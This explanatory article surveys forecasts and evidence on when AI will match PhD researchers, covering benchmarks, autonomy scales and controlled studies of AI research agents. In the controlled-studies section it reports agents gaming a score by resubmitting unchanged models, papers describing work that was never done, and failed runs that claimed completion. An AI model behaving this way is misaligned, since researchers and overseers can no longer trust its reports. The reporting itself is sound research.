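# When will AI match PhD researchers and make original research contributions? The evidence for and against near-term timelines

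## What is being forecast

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will do the work of research scientists concern two events. The first is the arrival of PhD-equivalent AI, meaning AI that equals a person with a doctorate. The second is the arrival of AI that makes original research contributions, which means it can form hypotheses, design studies to test them and advance a discipline. Company executives, scientists and professional forecasters have predicted dates for both, some now past and some as late as mid-century. They disagree about the speed of progress and, often without noticing, about what would count as either event.

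### The systems

Nearly all the systems in question run on a language model, a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Developers first pre-train the model on an enormous body of text. It predicts each next fragment of a word, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the errors. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure marks the attempts, and further adjustment makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Computer code is easy to score because it either passes its tests or fails them, but a theory of what causes inflation is hard to score. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) attributes part of the uneven progress between fields to differences in how easily people can check a result.

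A trained model can also do better by using more computing power on each answer, for instance to explore several approaches in parallel. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured this effect in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. On problems like those at the International Mathematical Olympiad, accuracy rose with computing power until it levelled off. Accuracy on doctoral-level exercises followed a similar curve but was much lower, and the team concluded that more computing power per answer would not be enough for research.

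An agent is a language model run in a loop. 4gravitons' *AI Can't Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans* (2025) describes the loop as a small extra program that carries out whatever action the model proposes, feeds back the outcome and requests another action. The software around the model, including its tools, memory and instructions, is called the harness. In DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, one component writes a proof, another looks for flaws and a third revises it, until the checker approves the proof or the attempts run out. Aletheia beat the company's earlier system on olympiad-style problems at every level of computing power tested, although both used the same underlying model. A score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) therefore measures a model and its harness together.

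### Where the forecast came from

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, compared the company's successive models to a toddler and a bright high-school pupil, and said that PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks was a couple of years away. The phrase "for specific tasks" is easy to leave out, but it substantially narrows the forecast.

A month later, Bloomberg reported on a five-level scale that OpenAI had shown its staff: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Reasoners can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools. Innovators can aid in invention. The two stages of the forecast roughly match these two levels. Both definitions are loose, and the second would also cover ordinary scientific instruments such as microscopes.

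The older and far more demanding target is the Nobel Turing Challenge, which the biologist Hiroaki Kitano set in 2016. It calls for a system that makes a Nobel-worthy discovery "fully or highly autonomously" by 2050, as Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* reported in October 2025. Ross King, a chemical-engineering researcher at Cambridge, helps organise the challenge. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), he judges progress to be ahead of schedule.

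### Equivalent to a PhD at what?

The phrase "PhD-level" most often refers to performance on exams. The questions would test a specialist, but someone else has written them and the answers already exist. Answering them is a real ability, but it is far from research. Feng and colleagues propose a scale of mathematical significance that puts exercises for doctoral students at level 0, alongside olympiad problems.

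A second meaning concerns research tasks that someone else has defined and that would take a specialist days to complete. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) calls this "AI as Research Associate". The researcher provides an idea, a goal, the constraints and a list of what has already failed. The agent draws up a detailed plan, writes the code or the formal mathematics, runs the experiments, keeps a log and hands over a report. The researcher still steers and checks the work, decides what merits publication and confirms that it is original. OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean much the same thing. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, seems to have had something similar in mind when he described current models as "at least as good as a solid and indefatigable PhD student" in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.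 He had got through weeks of routine work in a day by directing the models himself.

The forecast could also be about the whole work of a doctorate. A candidate chooses a question and a method, works through years of failures, writes up the result and defends it before examiners, who must agree that it adds something original to knowledge. Many doctoral students get their question from a supervisor, and some get the method too, but they still have to keep the whole project on track, which agents have tended to fail at. Scientific American describes a study of 57 agents in which systems completed individual research tasks about 70% of the time, but only 1% of projects that ran from idea through experiment to full report. The figures are from 2025 and newer systems do better, but failures compound in any project with many steps. If a project has thirteen steps, each with an independent 70%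 chance of success, the chance of completing them all is 0.7 to the power of 13, or about 1%.

### Four scales for an original contribution

An original contribution is a result that is new, correct and significant to specialists. Judging an AI's contribution also requires asking how much of the work the AI did. These are separate scales, and a system can rate high on one and at the bottom of another.

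DeepMind's trial on the Erdős problems shows how far a headline count of AI solutions can shrink when they are checked for correctness, relevance to the intended question, novelty and significance. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 of Paul Erdős's mathematical questions that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 candidate solutions, and human graders could reach a definite verdict on 200. Of those, 137 were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them answered a reading of the question that Erdős plainly did not intend, often a trivial one. For nine of the remaining 13, a solution was already in the literature. The other four were new, at least in part, but the team's experts judged that none amounted to a research paper. The model used in the trial is a year old, so these results are no guide to what AI can do now.

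Correctness can be hard to judge even in mathematics, where a researcher can write a proof as code in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. A Lean check covers only the statement in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper. After OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, a Cambridge-led team found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The team's leader thinks the code does contain a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

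Novelty is harder to establish, because a single forgotten article can disprove it. The Erdős answers included a result that two mathematicians had reached in passing in 1981, apparently without realizing that it settled an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues call their own novelty ratings an upper bound and warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution. Novelty is even harder to establish outside mathematics. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) notes that human experts often disagree about what counts as novelty when judging a whole research proposal.

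Specialists judge the significance of a result, sometimes slowly. The DeepMind scale runs from 0 (negligible novelty) through 1 (minor), 2 (publishable) and 3 (a major advance, fit for one of the five leading journals) to 4 (a landmark of generational importance). A problem's fame is a poor guide to the significance of its solution. In July 2026 an AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood for almost 90 years, but the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that it "tells us essentially nothing". There are a great many polynomials to search through, and machines are good at that kind of search.

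The definitions differ most on autonomy. Feng and colleagues use three grades: H for mainly human work, C for collaborations in which the human and the AI both contribute something essential, and A for results whose core mathematics came from the AI without essential human intervention. A person can still pose the question in grade A work. The team's leading example is a paper on "eigenweights", which are certain constants in arithmetic geometry. A mathematician asked for the constants in three families of cases, one after another, and Aletheia supplied all the mathematics. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) grades the posing of the question separately. F-0 means that a person supplied the specific target, F-1 that the AI reshaped the question in a way that changed the direction of the research, and F-2 that the AI was given only a broad field, found the question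 and argued for its importance. The eigenweights paper gets DeepMind's highest autonomy grade but, on a plain reading, only F-0 on this scale, so a claim of "autonomous research" is unclear unless it specifies the scale.

### From a posed problem to a line of research

People posed all the problems above. Proposing a hypothesis and then testing it is a step further. By 2009, King and colleagues had built Adam, a robot that did both in studying yeast genes. Adam stored rival hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and updated the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Adam could do this only in one small, highly structured area of biology. A forecast of "AI that forms and tests hypotheses" therefore needs to say how wide a range of research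 the AI must cover, or Adam would already fulfill it.

Today's systems have the breadth, but they often share the work of discovery with people. At the molecular biology laboratory that Anthropic announced in September 2026, agents running on the company's Claude models read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists do the experiments. One biologist responded to the laboratory's first claimed discovery by saying that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeated sequences is often the easy part, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*.

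Opening a line of research means posing a question or inventing a method that other people then take up. According to King, current AI systems rarely invent new experimental techniques or decide for themselves which problems are important, and none yet matches the open-ended autonomy of a first-rate scientist. In one partial case, an AI produced a new method and people found the next use for it. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry in May 2026, and The Decoder reports that human researchers then needed only a week to adapt the proof's core technique and disprove another major conjecture.

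### A worked example

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude. Roughly speaking, a person suggested the approach, and the AI used it to prove a conjecture that people had posed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers, which found every step valid.

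It is less clear how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. In a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz thought it clear that Alpöge had played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end. He credits Claude with a specific choice in the argument and, as IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) notes, admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics involved.

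The forecast event has already happened, by a wide margin, if PhD-equivalent AI means AI that can complete a research task someone else has defined. AI has also reached OpenAI's "innovators" level, which required only that it aid in invention. On DeepMind's two scales, the proof would presumably rate C for autonomy and, if specialists agree, 4 for significance, because the landmarks the scale's designers cite are proofs of comparable fame. The proof also counts as an original contribution if that means a new, correct and important result to which an AI contributed something essential.

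If the forecast requires grade A, this proof no longer qualifies, although the more modest eigenweights paper does. If the AI must choose the question, neither qualifies, and the Nobel Turing Challenge remains unmet for the same reason. The proof would also be hard to examine as a doctoral thesis. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, points out that no human has read the 17 million lines, and that a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages by Alpöge's estimate. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

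The verdict can depend on a single fact about the set-up. In August 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів*, an Anthropic employee with no special mathematical training told a model to try to prove a conjecture more than 150 years old that carries a million-dollar prize. The model worked alone for a day and a half, set up 60 subordinate agents and tried 650 ideas. Two staff mathematicians confirmed its results, but the prize was still on offer. That run had far more autonomy than the November proof but achieved much less.

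### The disagreement

People who think AI has made original research contributions, or nearly has, can argue that critics are holding it to a standard few scientists meet. Most researchers work on questions they inherited, using methods a colleague or supervisor pointed out, and still get credit. 4gravitons suggests that if a system told only to do good physics produced hypotheses its makers had never considered, it would be awkward to insist that the makers had done the work. Duede and Friedman go further in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, arguing that an AI could make a discovery without self-awareness or general understanding. On this view, a proof of a theorem that was open last year is a contribution, whatever went on inside the machine. Sceptics answer that this counts the part of research that was always easiest to hand over. *What Remains Human in Mathematics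 in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that the core of the work is recognising which questions matter and which ideas are really new, and in the famous cases people did that before the AI started. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (April 2026) noted that a sceptic could still describe every joint discovery as the work of humans using AI as a tool. The Riemann proof is compatible with that position, since a human posed the question and guided the AI. Mathematics also has exact targets and proofs that can be checked mechanically, which most sciences lack. And a discipline advances when its members understand something new, which the 17 million unread lines have not yet helped them do.

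## PhD-level examinations

Most claims that a model is "PhD-level" are based on three examinations: GPQA in the natural sciences, Humanity's Last Exam across more than a hundred academic subjects, and FrontierMath in mathematics. Specialists wrote all three to be very hard for the models available at the time, and newer models now answer most of the questions correctly.

### Questions that a web search cannot answer

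David Rein and seven colleagues released GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. That rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes identified afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, got 39%.

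Blind guessing would score 25%, so the raw scores overstate how many questions the test-takers could answer without guessing. If a test-taker can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses at the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, *k* was about 19% for GPT-4, 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts. These are rough estimates, since people can often rule out an option or two.

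Companies now mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The designers kept a question if the expert validators had answered it correctly and most of the non-experts had not. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 96.3% in a run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* compares this with 65% for experts, but that figure is for the wider set. LabIndex, a site that compiles benchmark data, gives 81.3% for experts on Diamond. Astra's score is well above both figures, but no human score on Diamond is an unbiased baseline, because the designers chose the questions partly by whether experts had answered them correctly.

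### Questions chosen because models failed them

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) from questions submitted by nearly 1,000 specialists, with $500,000 in prizes on offer (Phan, Gatti et al., *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). They first tested each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question advanced only if every model failed it, while a multiple-choice question could advance if one model answered correctly, to allow for lucky guesses. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test, and human reviewers with graduate degrees selected from those. The public exam has 2,500 questions. One is how many pairs of tendons attach to a small bone in a hummingbird's tail. Another involves identifying the closed syllables in a verse of Psalm 104,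 using recent scholarship on medieval Hebrew pronunciation.

The first scores were 2.7% for GPT-4o, 8.0% for o1 and, on the questions without images, 13.4% for o3-mini. These scores were low partly because the designers had removed questions that the models could answer. But Grok 2, which was not used in the filtering, scored only 3.0%, so the questions really were hard for that generation of models.

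In late 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first at 61.4%, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 59.1%. By late November, Artificial Analysis had moved HLE to its list of legacy benchmarks, as its *AI Model Evaluations* shows, and adopted HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

The 61% score is hard to compare with human performance because HLE has no counterpart to GPQA's expert score. No one has a doctorate in all of its subjects, which include hummingbird anatomy, Hebrew phonology and category theory. A specialist would presumably beat the model on some questions in their own narrow area but score far lower on the whole exam.

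### Problems meant to last for decades

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 has 50 research-level problems, which professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote as short research projects. Epoch warned that some might remain "unsolved by AI for decades" (quoted in *AI co-mathematician*, 2026).

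In Epoch's standard set-up, a model can reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens (fragments of words). It then submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. A correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit.

*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that the best model at the launch in July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3%. That is three of the 48 problems that Epoch had not made public. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) gives the launch figure as about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%. In May 2026 an agent system called the AI co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48, with no cap on computing power. QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. The model also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch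 declared the tier saturated. If the score covers only the private problems, as Epoch's scores usually do, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41.

The first and last of these scores come from different question sets. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of all problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the institute fixed 12 Tier 4 problems and dropped seven. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed much the same. The old set therefore understated what models could do, and the 48% score from May 2026 may have been much closer to the practical ceiling than it looked.

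But the correction cannot account for most of the rise. Even if o4-mini had solved all 12 of the problems that Epoch later fixed and received no credit for any of them, its score on the new set would still have been under 40%.

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian et al., 2025) introduced CritPt, a physics test meant to be closer to research. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 multi-part challenges, drawing on unpublished work. The Decoder compares the challenges to a capable graduate student's first independent project. In an early independent run, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 9.1%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 4.9%. Both models date from late 2025, so their scores are no guide to the best systems of late 2026. The designers have since issued a revised set. Artificial Analysis includes a hard subset of it in the composite index it uses to rank models,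 and has dropped GPQA from that index. The subset's inclusion suggests that the leading models cannot yet answer everything in CritPt.

### From a score to a researcher

Faulty questions usually make models look worse than they are, because a correct answer gets no credit when the official answer is wrong. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. In a later audit, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. Researchers at FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, had claimed that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues reviewed a sample from biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if a single dissent was enough to flag a question. A perfect candidate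 would probably score well short of 100% on HLE.

Epoch estimates, according to LabIndex, that about 8% of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, or roughly 16, may be invalid. Astra's score implies that it missed only about seven questions. If the estimate is right, Astra matched the official answer on at least nine invalid questions, whereas random guessing on all 16 would match about four. The score alone is not enough to tell whether the estimate is too high, the questions are merely ambiguous and the intended answer is easy to spot, or the model learned the published answers in training.

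That third possibility, leaked questions, is a general problem. GPQA and most of HLE are available online, where developers gather training text. HLE also has a private set of questions, held back to detect models that have merely memorized the public questions.

FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to a large part of it. *Thinking Machines* (2025) recounts the controversy when this became public, after OpenAI had announced a high score for its o3 model. Epoch and OpenAI replied that a verbal agreement barred the company from training on the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* provides a better check than that agreement. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch holds back the other 20. A model that had trained on the 28 should do better on those. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and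 five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. Astra later scored 97.6%, so it must have solved nearly all of the held-back problems too. Leakage may have raised that score slightly, but it does not explain it.

Short answers are a more serious limitation. They are easy to mark, but the marker never looks at the argument. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that a model can reach a correct answer through memory, pattern-matching or a shortcut, and concludes that it is not obvious how far such tests measure mathematical reasoning. A mathematician can also get the right answer by computing the first few cases and extending the pattern, without proving anything. FrontierMath's problems were designed to resist guessing, and HLE encouraged contributors to rework a question when a model got it right for bad reasons.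 Still, in DeepMind's trial on the Erdős problems, where mathematicians read whole arguments, most of the candidate solutions were fundamentally flawed.

Researchers also need to notice when they are wrong, which accuracy scores don't measure. Phan and colleagues asked each model to state its confidence alongside its answer. The models they tested in early 2025 got nearly every question wrong but stated high confidence in most of their wrong answers. For every model, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was above 70 percentage points.

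These examinations also don't test whether a model can choose a good problem. HLE prohibits open-ended questions and requires every answer to be unambiguous and easy to verify. A Tier 4 problem may resemble a small research project, but its author has already established that an answer exists, is unique and can be reached by known methods. Researchers have no such assurance, and they spend much of their time on questions that turn out to be badly posed or hopeless. Universities use examinations to pick doctoral students because people who can answer hard questions tend to be able to do research. That may not hold for language models, which learn in a very different way. Phan and colleagues write that a high score on their own examination, HLE, "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

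Even so, the scores reflect an ability that matters outside the examination, since the models that mastered Tier 4 in 2026 belong to the same generation as those that began to settle open problems in mathematics.

### Hassabis's objection

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate, rejected the "PhD-level" label in a September 2025 interview (The Singju Post, *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science*, 2025). "I think that's nonsense," he said, as Tangermann reported in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*. He said current systems could do some things at PhD level but not everything, and still made mistakes in simple school mathematics. Hassabis runs a competitor of the companies he was criticising, but that month's scores supported his view. Even on the easier Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, the leading model, GPT-5, scored just under 25%.

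The usual reply is that models soon passed each examination that was supposed to be out of reach. Models went from solving three Tier 4 problems to saturating the tier in 14 months, although Epoch had spoken of decades. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best models gained 30 percentage points on HLE in one year, and that tests designed to last for years were saturated within months. Scale AI, which has a newer examination to promote, no longer considers GPQA a strong signal of progress.

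This is a good reply to anyone who predicts that AI will fail a particular test for a long time, but it doesn't quite answer Hassabis's point. An examination score is an average over hard questions, so a model can raise it while still making mistakes that no doctoral student would make. To answer him, testers would have to show that such mistakes have become rare in ordinary work, and none of these examinations was designed to do that.

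The scores show that AI models match PhDs on examinations in some subjects. The evidence is firmest for biology, chemistry and physics, where Astra beats people who have a doctorate, or are close to getting one, on short questions in their own fields. It is nearly as firm for mathematics, where there is no matching human score, but Epoch estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours and the hardest take days. In the humanities and most of the other subjects in HLE, the models have remarkable breadth, but nobody has measured them against specialists on the same questions. A physics score on GPQA should not be treated as a measure of research ability in physics, because in CritPt's early results, models that did very well on the multiple-choice questions failed more than 90% of the research-style ones.

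## Controlled tests of research ability

In the summer of 2026, two teams tested the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on research projects lasting several days. In one study, its agents beat the ideas of experienced researchers, typically within a working day. In the other, specialists rejected both of the papers it wrote. Both tests were much more demanding than an examination, since the agents had to choose methods, run experiments and interpret the results. But only in the first study did the agents have a score to aim for, which a program could calculate for every attempt.

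### Research with a score

The successful agents worked on making language models better behaved. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten common failings, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failing, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce it by retraining a small model. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single graphics processor and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their scores and code so they could build on each other's findings.

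The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If the original model scores *b* on a safety benchmark and the retrained one scores *s*, where 1 is perfect, the method has achieved a share (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) of the possible improvement. The team combined the shares from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. The team also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

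The agents made progress on all ten failings. The top method for each also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failings, with up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven, which took them 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents with one of the human ideas didn't improve their results.

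This comparison favours the agents because the researchers submitted an idea and had no chance to revise it, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. The agents also stayed close to published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on an existing technique. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but none of the reported results came from those attempts.

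### Research without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, developed a test called a shadow evaluation for questions that have no automatic score. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the findings online. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the problem, then grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

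They ran it on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was about whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into traits and adjust each one separately by changing the model's internal numbers. The second was about building an alarm that goes off when a type of model designed for tables of data becomes materially less accurate on new data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, a separate budget for graphics processors and full access to the web.

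The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the alarm paper 1, a "strong reject". The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the team had to step in only for a few matters, such as a bug in the harness. Of the 11 collaborators who predicted beforehand whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, nine expected that they would. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas.

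The agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses failed. The personality agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. Within 14 hours, the alarm agent had considered and rejected six approaches, based on small tests with artificially altered data. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for another approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

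A separate reviewer agent read the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. It warned them about many of the problems that the human authors later found, but it was more lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to work that the human authors rejected outright. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the mildest of several outside reviewing tools. They also left most of their money unspent. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports the two bills as $1,130 and $1,235.

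The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The sample of only two papers is a bigger problem. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a "weak accept". If that was the true rate, both papers would have failed about half the time.

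### Was the harness to blame?

Two thirds of the collaborators thought a weak harness might explain a failed run. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, and a bug crashed the alarm agent's session 14 times and the personality agent's 5 times. The agents lost some of their context with each restart. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, because the two runs failed in the same ways despite having different numbers of them.

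To check, they gave the alarm question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness, Codex. This agent found and used real-world data, which was a clear improvement, but it made no novel contribution either. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its chosen one at a proper scale.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with newer models. It tested nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, mostly in their developers' own harnesses. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields from plasma physics to quantum computing, and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The agents received those conditions along with the original paper, its code and its data. They had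 no time limit, and the team relaunched any agent that stopped before it judged its work complete, for up to five rounds.

None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or reported numbers that didn't match its records. Astra passed that check on 11 of the 15 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed it. Newer models therefore seem to report their work much more reliably. Astra's failure to meet the scientists' full standard on any of the 15 problems doesn't rule out occasional success, since an agent that could solve 18% of such problems would have about a 5% chance of failing all 15.

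A paper failed if it missed a single item on the list. This strict standard may explain why Opus 4.8 never passed the integrity check here, although Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it had misrepresented its results in their study. Another weakness is that Lee and colleagues used Astra to grade all the papers, including its own.

Other studies have found the same tendency to claim success. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) tested ten models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, and 641 of the 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. A researcher who read only the final message would have been misled in about three quarters of those failures.

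### How good are the ideas?

Some of the early optimism about AI originality came from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si et al., 2024), a study in which people judged ideas that no one had yet tried. The study involved more than 100 researchers in language processing. In blind reviews, AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the experts' own ideas. But when researchers later carried out ideas from the study, the AI's advantage disappeared, as Kanke (2026) recounts in *rTaste*. The models tested are now very old, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any study that only asks people to read ideas.

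The largest study of that kind is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026). They invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences to judge AI hypotheses about the problem in their own paper. Twenty-six models generated the hypotheses from the problem and its background, without seeing the paper's answer. The 6,749 scientists who took part rated the hypotheses on novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true and whether they would adopt the idea.

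People rarely propose that there is no effect or no relationship between two things, and every model did so even less often. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from a literature in which null results seldom appear. This is a handicap because much research consists of ruling things out. Ideas in the social sciences scored worst on novelty, feasibility and likelihood.

The scientists' willingness to adopt an idea is weaker evidence of its quality. They preferred ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel, so an original suggestion could have scored badly. They also rated only AI ideas, so we don't know how a colleague's suggestions would have scored. Of the 26 models, 19 were chat models that do not reason before answering, and these produced a much narrower range of ideas than the reasoning models did.

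Kanke tested current models' research ideas by having the proposed experiments run. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each read seven new papers on language processing. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, ranked them by how worthwhile they were to pursue, and estimated the chance that each would produce a stated result. Other agents then ran the experiments, and three models judged the outcomes, rating 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new.

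Only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way that was not obvious, and 5% of the experiments that ran opened a new direction. The models were also poor at picking their best idea. A model's top choice was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than the first experiment the model wrote down. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the non-obvious experiments, so this ability varies a lot even among recent models. However, all the judges were AI models, and each experiment had at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor, which rules out most ambitious ideas.

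Agents with more time and freedom also stayed close to existing work. From August to November 2026, 936 agents in 35 laboratories ran their own studies within broad themes that people had chosen. They criticised one another's plans and founded a journal. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 20% of their papers introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 89% of comparable human preprints.

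According to the Russian-language report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), two AI judges gave the agents' papers 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour and the human papers 7.00. The agents' papers scored slightly lower on novelty, at 7.05 against 7.45. The rigour scores deserve some suspicion, because the same project found that running the code and data revealed flaws that AI reviewers missed when they read only the text. Bao and colleagues also found that the ratings of the AI judges they prompted correlated with experts' ratings at 0.35 at most.

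In a smaller trial, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents received a sentence or two about a research area and had to come up with their own research question. AI reviewers judged the five resulting papers to be at or near conference workshop standard, but rated their novelty low.

### Passing peer review

Several companies have tested their systems on human reviewers instead. The best-known case is the AI Scientist, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI. The system generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Sakana's team sent three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading AI conference. Reviewers read the finished manuscripts without knowing who or what had written each one. One paper, which reported that a promising training technique didn't work, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Those scores were high enough for acceptance, but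 the team withdrew the paper, as agreed in advance. *Nature* published a paper describing the system in March 2026.

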